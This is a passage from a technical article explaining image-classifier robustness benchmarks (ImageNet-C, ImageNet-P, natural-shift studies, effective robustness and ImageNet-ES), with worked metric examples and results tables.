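Real changes of light are almost absent as well. The "brightness" corruption adds the same positive constant to every pixel's brightness, so it only lightens images and doesn't move shadows or create highlights. The "contrast" corruption only lowers contrast, to 5% of the original at level 5. None of the 15 corruptions directly reproduces a dark photograph like those the 2005 team made by closing the camera's aperture. The "defocus blur" corruption blurs the whole image equally, whereas a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp.

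Because ImageNet-C's corruptions are computed, anyone with labelled images and the code can make corrupted versions of those images, which would have been impractical with cameras. But the benchmark covers only the kinds of damage that are easy to program, and a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can handle other kinds.

### Corruption error and mCE

Fog is harder for a classifier than extra brightness, so a plain average of the errors would mix tests of very different difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

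Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images that the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and B(s, c) the same percentage for AlexNet. Then

- corruption error for c = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [B(1, c) + … + B(5, c)]
- mean corruption error (mCE) = the average corruption error over the 15 corruptions

Researchers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores exactly 100. Lower is better, and a model that does worse than AlexNet scores above 100. An mCE of 76.7 does not mean the model gets 76.7% of the images wrong.

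A model with few errors on clean images has a head start on this score. To measure only the harm from the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error at each of the five levels:

relative corruption error for c = [(E(1, c) − E(clean)) + … + (E(5, c) − E(clean))] / [(B(1, c) − B(clean)) + … + (B(5, c) − B(clean))]

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

Suppose a model gets 24% of clean images wrong, and its errors under fog add up to 300 over the five levels. The baseline gets 44% of clean images wrong, and its errors add up to 395. The two scores are

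- corruption error = 300 / 395 ≈ 0.76
- relative corruption error = (300 − 5 × 24) / (395 − 5 × 44) = 180 / 175 ≈ 1.03

On average, fog raises the model's error from 24% to 60%, an increase of 36 points, and the baseline's from 44% to 79%, an increase of 35. The model therefore scores 24% better than the baseline on error under fog but 3% worse on the increase in error. It is still the better choice for classifying foggy photographs because it gets far more of them right.

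### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost the same pattern in real networks. All the networks in this table learned from clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
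| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an mCE 23 points lower than AlexNet's but a relative mCE 5 points higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed. However, two newer networks, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101, improved on both scores. Larger versions of a design were usually more robust.

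The conclusion about ResNet-50 depends on how one measures the loss of accuracy. The scores and AlexNet's published errors together imply that ResNet-50's accuracy falls from about 76% on clean images to 39% on corrupted ones, and AlexNet's from about 57% to 21%. ResNet-50 loses slightly more points (37 compared with 35) but keeps about half of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet keeps little more than a third. AlexNet's lower clean accuracy also limits how many points it can lose. Under impulse noise, it classifies only 8% of the images correctly on average, so its error can't rise much further.

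The relative mCE also weights mild corruptions heavily. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points on average, compared with 45 for Gaussian noise. Because a model's relative corruption error is divided by this increase, one more point of error adds about 5.8 points to the score under JPEG compression but about 2.2 under Gaussian noise. ResNet-50's two worst relative scores are 146 for elastic distortion and 132 for JPEG, both mild corruptions for AlexNet. Without these two, its relative mCE would be 99.8 instead of 105.0. It is therefore safer to say that ResNet-50 was about as robust as AlexNet on this measure than to say it was less robust.

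Neither score shows which corruptions a classifier handles poorly. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57 for brightness but 89 for frosted glass blur. A team that wants to use a classifier in foggy weather should probably look at the fog results before the average.

### ImageNet-P: does the answer stay the same?

ImageNet-P measures how much a classifier's predictions change when the image barely changes. Users will soon stop trusting a security camera if its software identifies a parked van as a van, then an ambulance, then a van again while the light hardly changes.

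ImageNet-P turns each validation image into short sequences of frames. There are ten kinds of sequence: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, shifting, rotating, tilting and rescaling. In a shifting sequence, for example, the picture moves sideways one pixel per frame. Each step is so small that the last frame, about 30 steps later, is still a good photograph.

These movements add some of the geometric changes that ImageNet-C lacks, but only limited ones. The tilt rotates the flat photograph slightly in space, so it can't show the hidden side of a van.

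The score counts how often the classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next:

- flip probability = number of neighbouring frame pairs with different answers / number of neighbouring frame pairs
- flip rate = the model's flip probability / AlexNet's flip probability
- mean flip rate (mFR) = the average flip rate over the ten kinds of sequence

ImageNet-P scores noise sequences differently because their frames don't follow one another in time. Each frame is the clean image with fresh noise, so the benchmark compares the classifier's prediction for each frame with its prediction for the clean image.

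When the picture gradually changed size, ResNet-18 changed its answer in 15.6% of the steps, or almost five times per photograph over 30 steps. AlexNet's flip probability on the same sequences was 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 15.6 / 23.5, or about 66%.

In ImageNet-P, a flip is any change in the predicted label, even from one wrong label to another. For an image of an otter, a change from "beaver" to "seal" is a flip, but it would not count as one in a paired comparison that only tracks whether each answer is right or wrong.

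The flip probability doesn't use the correct label, so a stable model may still be wrong. Suppose a sequence shows an otter in 31 frames. A classifier that predicts "beaver" every time has no flips and no correct predictions. A second classifier predicts "otter" in 29 frames but misclassifies two nonadjacent frames in the middle. Each mistake causes one flip away from "otter" and one flip back, so it has 4 flips in 30 steps, a flip probability of 13%. The second classifier is clearly more useful, although its score is worse. A third classifier might switch from "otter" to "beaver" halfway through and never switch back, which would give it only one flip even though it got about half of the frames wrong.

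High accuracy limits how often predictions flip, because a flip between two frames of the same photograph requires at least one wrong answer. The flip probability for neighbouring frames is therefore at most twice the error rate. This may explain why VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 compared with 84.7) but a better mFR (66.9 compared with 72.8), a result that surprised Hendrycks and Dietterich. VGG-19 makes fewer errors on clean images, and the frames of ImageNet-P are close to clean. The seven networks in their main comparison rank the same by mFR as by clean error, except for SqueezeNet, a small network.

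Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the list of the five most likely labels gets reordered, which matters for applications that show several suggestions. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to VGG-19 improved its mFR slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1, but worsened its score for the top five labels from 78.6 to 80.5.

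Adversarial Logit Pairing was a defence against deliberately misleading images, and other researchers had already broken it. It still reduced the flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, so a method that fails in the worst case can still help a lot in the average case.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how classifiers handle unfamiliar corruptions, as people do when they see a new photo filter. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C or the perturbations in ImageNet-P, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may train on any other image dataset and may use ordinary variations such as cropping and mirroring, as well as other distortions such as uniform noise.

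The rule matters because training on one corruption mostly helps with that corruption. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers trained separate copies of an image classifier, each on 10,000 images that were either blurred or noisy. The copies got better at classifying new images with the corruption they were trained on, but no better or worse at classifying images with the other. A model trained on all 15 corruptions could therefore get an excellent mCE and still fail on other corruptions.

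Correcting one kind of damage can make a classifier perform worse overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the images before passing them to ResNet-50, and its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The program seems to have blurred fine details in images without noise, which cancelled the gains on the noisy ones. This loss would not have shown up in a benchmark that tested only noise.

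For tuning a model, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four more corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. Some researchers now reverse the roles of the two sets. *BIRD* (2025) transferred robustness from "teacher" models trained on the 15 test corruptions to "student" models, then tested the students on the four extra corruptions. This respects the purpose of the rule, since the final test still uses different corruptions from the training. But Gaussian blur is so similar to defocus blur, one of the 15, that it is hardly a new kind of damage.

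The rule is harder to apply to methods that adjust a model during testing. Like earlier studies of such methods, *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, which leaves 750,000 of the 3.75 million images. The model gets no labels but adapts to the corrupted test images, so its results and an mCE measure different things and aren't comparable.

### Recent scores

For several years, researchers mostly tried to lower the mCE of ResNet-50 without changing its design. The best score on the leaderboard copied by Ecosyste.ms is 53.6, achieved by combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that vary the training images. The combination's error on clean images was 24.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50's, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. AugMix alone reached an mCE of 65.3 and lowered the mFR on ImageNet-P from 58.0 to 37.4.

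Newer networks and much larger training sets have since produced far lower scores. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method that selects the parts of a network whose signals change least under corruption. The method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4. Modern training recipes alone lowered it more, to 66.5. The lowest scores in the next table come from *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision model by Meta and compares it with eight others on ImageNet-C.

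| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019 result) | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | ImageNet | 80.7 | 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base, with the method of Yang and colleagues | ImageNet | 82.9 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | More than 40 billion image-text pairs | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| PEcore | 86 billion image-text samples | 89.3 | 22.7 |
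| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion selected Instagram images, plus other images and public datasets | 88.4 | 19.6 |

For the last three models, the researchers kept the trained network fixed and added a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. If the mCE of 19.6 is scaled by AlexNet's errors in the usual way, DINOv3 misclassifies roughly 15% of the corrupted images, compared with 11.6% of the clean ones. That is an increase of about 4 points, compared with 37 points for ResNet-50 in 2019.

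Clean accuracy explains little of the difference among the best models. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is 10 points higher. The training data may explain more, since many web images are already blurred or compressed, a problem that led to LAION-C.

Small differences between published scores call for some caution, because papers don't all run the benchmark the same way. *DINOv3* tests its model on images of 512 by 512 pixels, while the ResNet-50 leaderboard uses 224 by 224. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), which presents a method for combining several models, reports an mCE over 19 corruptions instead of 15. It also subtracts the clean error from the mCE to measure the loss of performance. The subtraction only makes sense if its "mCE" is a plain average error, because the original mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's errors.

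## The 204-model study: do scores on altered images predict results on new ones?

By 2020, researchers had found many ways to lower a classifier's error on ImageNet-C. But people usually need classifiers to work on photographs from other cameras, places and years, rather than on images altered by software. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether progress on altered images carries over to new ones. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions.

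The researchers call a distribution shift synthetic if someone made it by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts carried over weakly or not at all to natural ones. An early 2019 version of the paper was titled *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*.

### The models and the test sets

The team sorted the classifiers into three groups. The 78 standard models learned only from the usual ImageNet training photographs, without any special attention to robustness. Another 86 had a robustness intervention, meaning a change in training or design that should make a model more robust, such as training on noisy images. The last 30 learned from far more data, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs. (These published counts add up to 194, not 204.)

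The synthetic tests include 38 corruptions but only 20 different kinds. Eighteen kinds count twice because the team tested both the stored JPEG files from the original corruption sets and versions that its own software computed in memory. The team also included adversarial attacks and a copy of ImageNet in the style of paintings.

There are seven natural shifts:

| Test set | Content |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, which Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
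| ObjectNet | Objects in varied positions, against varied backgrounds; 113 of its categories are also in ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 1,109 frames from videos |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 2,530 frames from YouTube videos |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | The same frames, each with up to 20 similar frames from just before and after |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | As above, for the YouTube videos |
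| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 classified wrongly |

The two tests with neighbouring frames credit a model only if it classifies every frame in the group correctly, so they measure a kind of worst case. The other sets have no before-and-after pairs, so it is harder to tell why a model fails on them.

ImageNetV2 is the most puzzling of the seven because its makers tried not to change anything, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified both sets about equally well. Another group blamed a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had selected the photographs, and estimated that the drop would be only 3.6 points without it. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but this matters less for comparing models, since all of them were tested on the same photographs.

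### Effective and relative robustness

Suppose model A falls from 80% on the clean test set to 75% under a shift, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is 1 point more accurate under the shift, but it started 10 points higher and lost 14 points, while A lost 5. Taori and colleagues use this pair to show that clean accuracy is a confounder. It affects accuracy under the shift, so ranking models by shifted accuracy alone mixes robustness with general skill.

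Their solution is to work out how accurate an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would be under the shift. They plot the standard models with clean accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a straight line. Both axes use the logit scale, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. A step from 98% to 99% therefore counts for more than a step from 50% to 51%. They chose this scale because it gave the best straight lines. If x is clean accuracy and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, then

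- logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where the fit determines w and b
- effective robustness ρ = actual accuracy under the shift − β(x)

An invented baseline with w = 1 and b = −ln 2 halves the odds of a correct answer, where the odds are p / (1 − p).

- Model A has clean odds of 80/20 = 4. Half of that is 2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 2/3, or 66.7%. Its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points.
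- Model B has clean odds of 90/10 = 9. Half of that is 4.5, which corresponds to 4.5/5.5, or 81.8%. Its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

A did better than expected from its clean accuracy, and B did worse. Both values would change if the baseline came from a different group of models.

Effective robustness can be high for a model that nobody should use. Imagine an ordinary model that lies exactly on the line, with 90% clean accuracy and 81.8% under the shift, and an intervention that turns it into model A. Effective robustness rises from 0 to 8.3 points, but the model now makes more errors on both test sets. The team therefore adds a second measure:

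relative robustness τ = shifted accuracy with the intervention − shifted accuracy of the same model without it

Here τ = 75 − 81.8 = −6.8 points. The opposite also occurs, when an intervention raises clean accuracy and moves the model up along the line, so that τ is positive and ρ stays at zero. This improves the model but not its robustness. A useful robustness intervention needs both τ and ρ to be positive.

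Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, gave results like those in the invented case. On the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

### What predicted accuracy on new photographs

Clean accuracy was by far the best predictor. For the standard models, the line fitted to clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² rounds to 1.00). It explained 95% on ObjectNet and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on single frames from YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

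ImageNet-A was the exception. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Its photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong, so the set was mainly hard for ResNet-50 and weaker models.

Hardly any intervention moved a model far from the line. The main exception was more training data, and even then the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 categories instead of 1,000, and about 1.5 points for several trained on Instagram images. The most accurate model, trained with 300 million extra images from Google, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

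Quantity alone therefore doesn't explain the gains. The team also trained some models on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training set and others on only 125 of its categories. This changed the models' clean accuracy but not their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. More varied data may explain the gains, but these experiments couldn't show that because every smaller set was a random sample of the same collection.

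### How well each corruption predicts

Taori and colleagues measured transfer by computing each model's effective robustness under a synthetic shift and under a natural one, then correlating the two across the non-standard models. The correlation between the average over all corruptions and ImageNetV2 was about 0.25, so one explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was close to zero.

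Training that greatly improves accuracy on altered images may barely improve robustness on new ones. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had the best score on the ImageNet-C leaderboard. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was 58.3%, almost 17 points above the ordinary ResNet-50's 41.6%. On ImageNetV2, its effective robustness was −0.1 points, only 0.7 points above the ordinary model's −0.8.

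Some corruptions predicted better than others. The table shows correlations for some of them, with the two video columns taken from ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single frames | Neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brightness, stored files | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Brightness, in memory | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
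| Saturation, stored files | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian blur, stored files | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian blur, in memory | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian noise, stored files | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression, stored files | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Scores on images with altered brightness, saturation or blur are the best predictors of results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Scores on images with added noise or compression are nearly useless for predicting results on those two datasets, but they predict results on neighbouring video frames well. The best corruption to test therefore depends on the natural shift being studied.

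Building a benchmark on these differences would be risky. The correlation between Gaussian blur and ObjectNet is 0.40 with the stored files and −0.07 with the in-memory version, although both are supposed to be the same corruption. Training against a well-correlated corruption didn't help much. One model trained on images with altered saturation lost only 1 point under that corruption, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but on video it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

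The low correlations count less against corruption tests if the models differed little under the natural shift. In the published list, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points, while average accuracy on corrupted images ranges from 18% to 72%. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little that no test could have predicted much of practical importance.

Ignoring clean accuracy can make a test seem much better at predicting robustness than it is. Gu and colleagues earlier reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness on video. The larger study, which subtracts the effect of clean accuracy, found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. Different video frames may account for some of the gap. Taori and colleagues also mention a study of misspelled words that found similarly limited transfer from artificial errors to natural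 ones, an issue discussed again under Brittlebench.

### Real blur, paintings and French shops

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues defended synthetic tests in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They assembled four natural test sets and checked whether methods that help on ImageNet-C also help on these sets.

The most direct check used 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, which the team found by searching for an ImageNet category together with the word "blurry". Four things that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blur: larger models, self-attention (a design that helps a network relate distant parts of an image), varied changes to the training images, and training on more data. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. This is good evidence that computed blur can stand in for real blur. But blur is only one of the corruption groups in ImageNet-C, and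 nobody measured how blurred each photograph was, so the check can't validate the severity levels.

The second set, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same categories barely changed (7.9% and 8.0%), so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Training on ten times as many labelled photographs lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only about one percentage point.

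The same methods helped little on the other two sets. One consists of shop fronts from Google Street View. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shop fronts misclassified 27.2% of new North American images and 56.7% of French ones. AugMix, the best of the four training methods tested, lowered the French error rate to 55.4%. The last set has photographs of clothes that differ in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. No method improved results there by more than its gain on ordinary clothing photographs would predict.

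Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong because two of their four test sets showed hardly any transfer. But the results contradict a general claim that such benchmarks predict nothing. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their study and confirmed the gain, with an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. Across all their non-standard models, corruption robustness correlated with ImageNet-R robustness at only 0.35, but the correlation was 0.76 without the adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data.

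The two teams therefore disagree less about the measurements than about what to conclude from them. Corruptions mostly change texture and fine detail, and robustness to them seems to carry over to natural shifts that do the same, such as blur and painting. There is little evidence that it carries over to images taken in a different country or from an unusual viewpoint.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

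ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so its average score gives a lot of weight to fine detail. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested whether a more balanced selection of corruptions would better predict robustness to natural shifts.

The researchers started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training on one also improves robustness to the other, where robustness is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Suppose training on noise raises this ratio by 0.40 for noise and 0.10 for blur, while training on blur raises it by 0.20 for blur and 0.10 for noise. Training on noise then helps with blur half as much as training on blur does (0.10/0.20), and training on blur helps with noise a quarter as much as training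 on noise does (0.10/0.40). The overlap score is the average of the two, 0.375. Negative averages count as 0.

A clustering program then grouped corruptions with similar overlap scores into six categories. Five have an obvious theme: spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour. The sixth is a mixture. As a check, the team measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for those in different categories.

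The team next drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs. They correlated the models' losses on these benchmarks with their losses on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

| Set of corruptions | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with the five natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, three from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| Six categories, one from each | 6 | 0.716 |
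| Six categories, three from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-P | 10 | 0.650 |

Covering more categories helped even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. When the team made sets of 12 corruptions increasingly unbalanced, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

The advantage over ImageNet-C is small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, the balanced sets of 18 did worse than ImageNet-C (0.785 compared with 0.857). Laugros and colleagues don't explain why. With 21 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.38 to 0.87, so establishing a difference of 0.05 would take many more models.

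These correlations are also open to the objection about clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, which they accept is only fair between models with similar clean accuracy. They report that their 21 models meet this condition, but two of them, a ResNet-18 and a network trained on Instagram images, scored 69.8% and 84.2% on clean images in the 204-model study. This difference probably helps explain why ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 correlate at 0.857 in their study and at about 0.25 in the 204-model study. The advice to balance the categories is sensible, but it still needs a test that controls for clean accuracy.

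### Models trained on web data

Effective robustness assumes that clean accuracy means the same thing for every model. That was reasonable while nearly all models learned from ImageNet, but it became doubtful with CLIP, which learns from captioned web images and classifies a photograph by picking the category name that fits it best. CLIP models seemed far more robust than any earlier model.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that this verdict can depend on which clean test set is used. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the natural shift. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the clean test was made from YFCC.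 This happens because a model tends to score lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a low accuracy under the shift and an ordinary result looks like a gain.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two clean tests, one for each source of training data. With clean accuracies x and y, the line becomes a plane:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

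They applied this to 14 CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned images from LAION, a large web collection. These are the average values of effective robustness, in percentage points:

| Natural shift | With ImageNet as the only clean test | With ImageNet and LAION as clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| Sketches | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
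| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The apparent advantage disappears on average. The plane also predicts much better than the line. On ImageNet-R, the plane explains 98% of the variation among models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, while the line explains 22%.

Web data can still help someone who needs to classify sketches, even if effective robustness is zero. If LAION contains many drawings, a model's score on the second clean test already reflects its skill with them, so the calculation doesn't count that skill as robustness. The method shows that the models' accuracy on new images is about what their accuracy on familiar images would predict, but it doesn't show whether the familiar images now include sketches.

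A more practical limit, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the method requires full knowledge of each model's training data, so it can't be used on models with private data, such as DINOv3. The result also covers only natural shifts, so it doesn't show whether the corruption scores of web-trained models predict their performance on new photographs.

The natural test sets are also dated. Li and colleagues point out that their designers defined them as shifts away from ImageNet, and that they have become easier for models trained on the web. Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020. Training on a billion Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram is full of artwork, which ImageNet's makers had deliberately excluded, so Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift for that network.

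*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on controlled tests alone. It found that foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, did well on controlled datasets but often less well on real-world ones. Real-world data can contain several shifts at once, including some that nobody has noticed. The study's controlled datasets vary the content of images more than their quality, so this is only indirect evidence about corruptions.

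Some researchers now use the term "effective robustness" for a simpler quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy and notes that this conflicts with the older meaning. The ratio needs no baseline, but unlike the older measure, it still varies with clean accuracy. Under the hypothetical shift that halves the odds, a model with 90% clean accuracy falls to 81.8% and keeps 91% of its accuracy, while one with 60% falls to 42.9% and keeps 71%. Both lie exactly on the baseline, so their effective robustness in the 2020 sense is zero. To address this, the 2026 study also compares models at points in training where their clean accuracy is the same.

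## ImageNet-ES and 3D Common Corruptions: real light, real cameras and scene geometry

ImageNet-C contains almost no realistic changes of light, and its fog and blur do not depend on how far away objects are. Two later benchmarks address these gaps. ImageNet-ES (environment and sensor) uses real lamps and a real camera. 3D Common Corruptions creates its corruptions in software, as ImageNet-C does, but most of them depend on the three-dimensional layout of the scene.

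### Photographing a screen in a dark room

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed ImageNet pictures again instead of altering the files. They put a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room. The screen showed one picture at a time, and the computer-controlled camera photographed it at different settings with the lamps on or off. The camera and screen stayed in place, so the framing didn't change and the original label still applied.

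The test set uses three values for each of three settings. All three affect brightness, and each has a side effect in ordinary scenes:

| Setting | Values | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light | 250, 2,000, 16,000 | High values add noise |
| Shutter speed, the time the sensor collects light | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1000 second | Slow speeds blur anything that moves |
| Aperture, the size of the lens opening | f/5, f/9, f/16 | A wide opening (f/5) keeps only part of the scene sharp |

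This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 controlled photographs per picture and light. The team also took five photographs with automatic exposure, because the camera may choose slightly different settings each time. The size of the test set is therefore

1,000 pictures × 2 light settings × (27 + 5) photographs = 64,000.

Another 1,000 pictures, photographed with 64 combinations of settings, form a separate set for tuning and training.

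The brightest combination would record a signal about 160,000 times (250 × 10 × 64) as strong as the darkest if the sensor had no upper limit. Many photographs are therefore almost black or white, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some have lost the features needed to recognise the object. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports ISO values of up to 12,800 in the tuning set, compared with at most 3,200 in its own collection of photographs. An average over all 27 settings includes errors that are weak evidence about robustness, as are errors on the most damaged images in ImageNet-C.

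The settings don't form a severity scale either, since a photograph can be too dark or too bright and a slow shutter can make up for a narrow aperture. ImageNet-ES mainly tests exposure and noise. A slow shutter causes no motion blur because nothing moves in front of the camera, and a wide aperture can't leave the background out of focus because the screen is flat.

### From a screen to printed pictures

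Most objects only reflect light, but a screen produces its own, so the picture stays visible when the lamps go off. With automatic exposure, turning the lamps on or off changed model accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, so the benchmark was a weak test of lighting.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the same 1,000 test pictures on low-glare A4 plastic sheets. They fixed each sheet to a board with magnets, 28 centimetres from the camera, and lit it in six ways that differ in brightness and direction. They left out the setting with both lamps off because it produced black photographs. As before, they took 32 photographs of each picture under each light, so ImageNet-ES Diverse has 1,000 × 6 × 32 = 192,000 photographs.

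The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the twelve models tested on both sets. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, 27 settings | Prints, automatic | Prints, 27 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
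| OpenCLIP, largest version | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

The averages for the prints are low partly because the researchers kept the 27 settings from the first dataset, many of which let in too little light for paper. With one photograph at the fastest shutter speed, ResNet-18 got 42.5% right on the screen but 0.6% on prints, about the same as guessing at random among 200 categories.

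The results with automatic exposure are more informative because those photographs look fairly consistent to people. Even the largest DINOv2 fell from 94.7% to 62.8% on prints, whereas DINOv3 loses only about 4 points on average on ImageNet-C. The models and test pictures differ, but the contrast suggests that a low mCE doesn't guarantee good results with a real camera.

Automatic exposure did worse on average than the 27 fixed settings on the screen, even though many of those settings are extreme, but it did better on prints. The dark surroundings of the bright screen may have led the camera to brighten the picture too much. The low screen scores may therefore reflect this unusual scene as much as a general weakness of automatic exposure.

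Photographing a screen probably doesn't lower accuracy much by itself. At the best fixed settings, the largest DINOv2 scored 94.2%, almost the same as on the original images, although ResNet-50 lost about 6 points.

### Do computed corruptions prepare a model for real ones?

Baek and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning ResNet-50, which means training an already trained network a little further. They used several mixtures of images and measured accuracy on the same categories in three test sets:

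| Fine-tuning images | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals with cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
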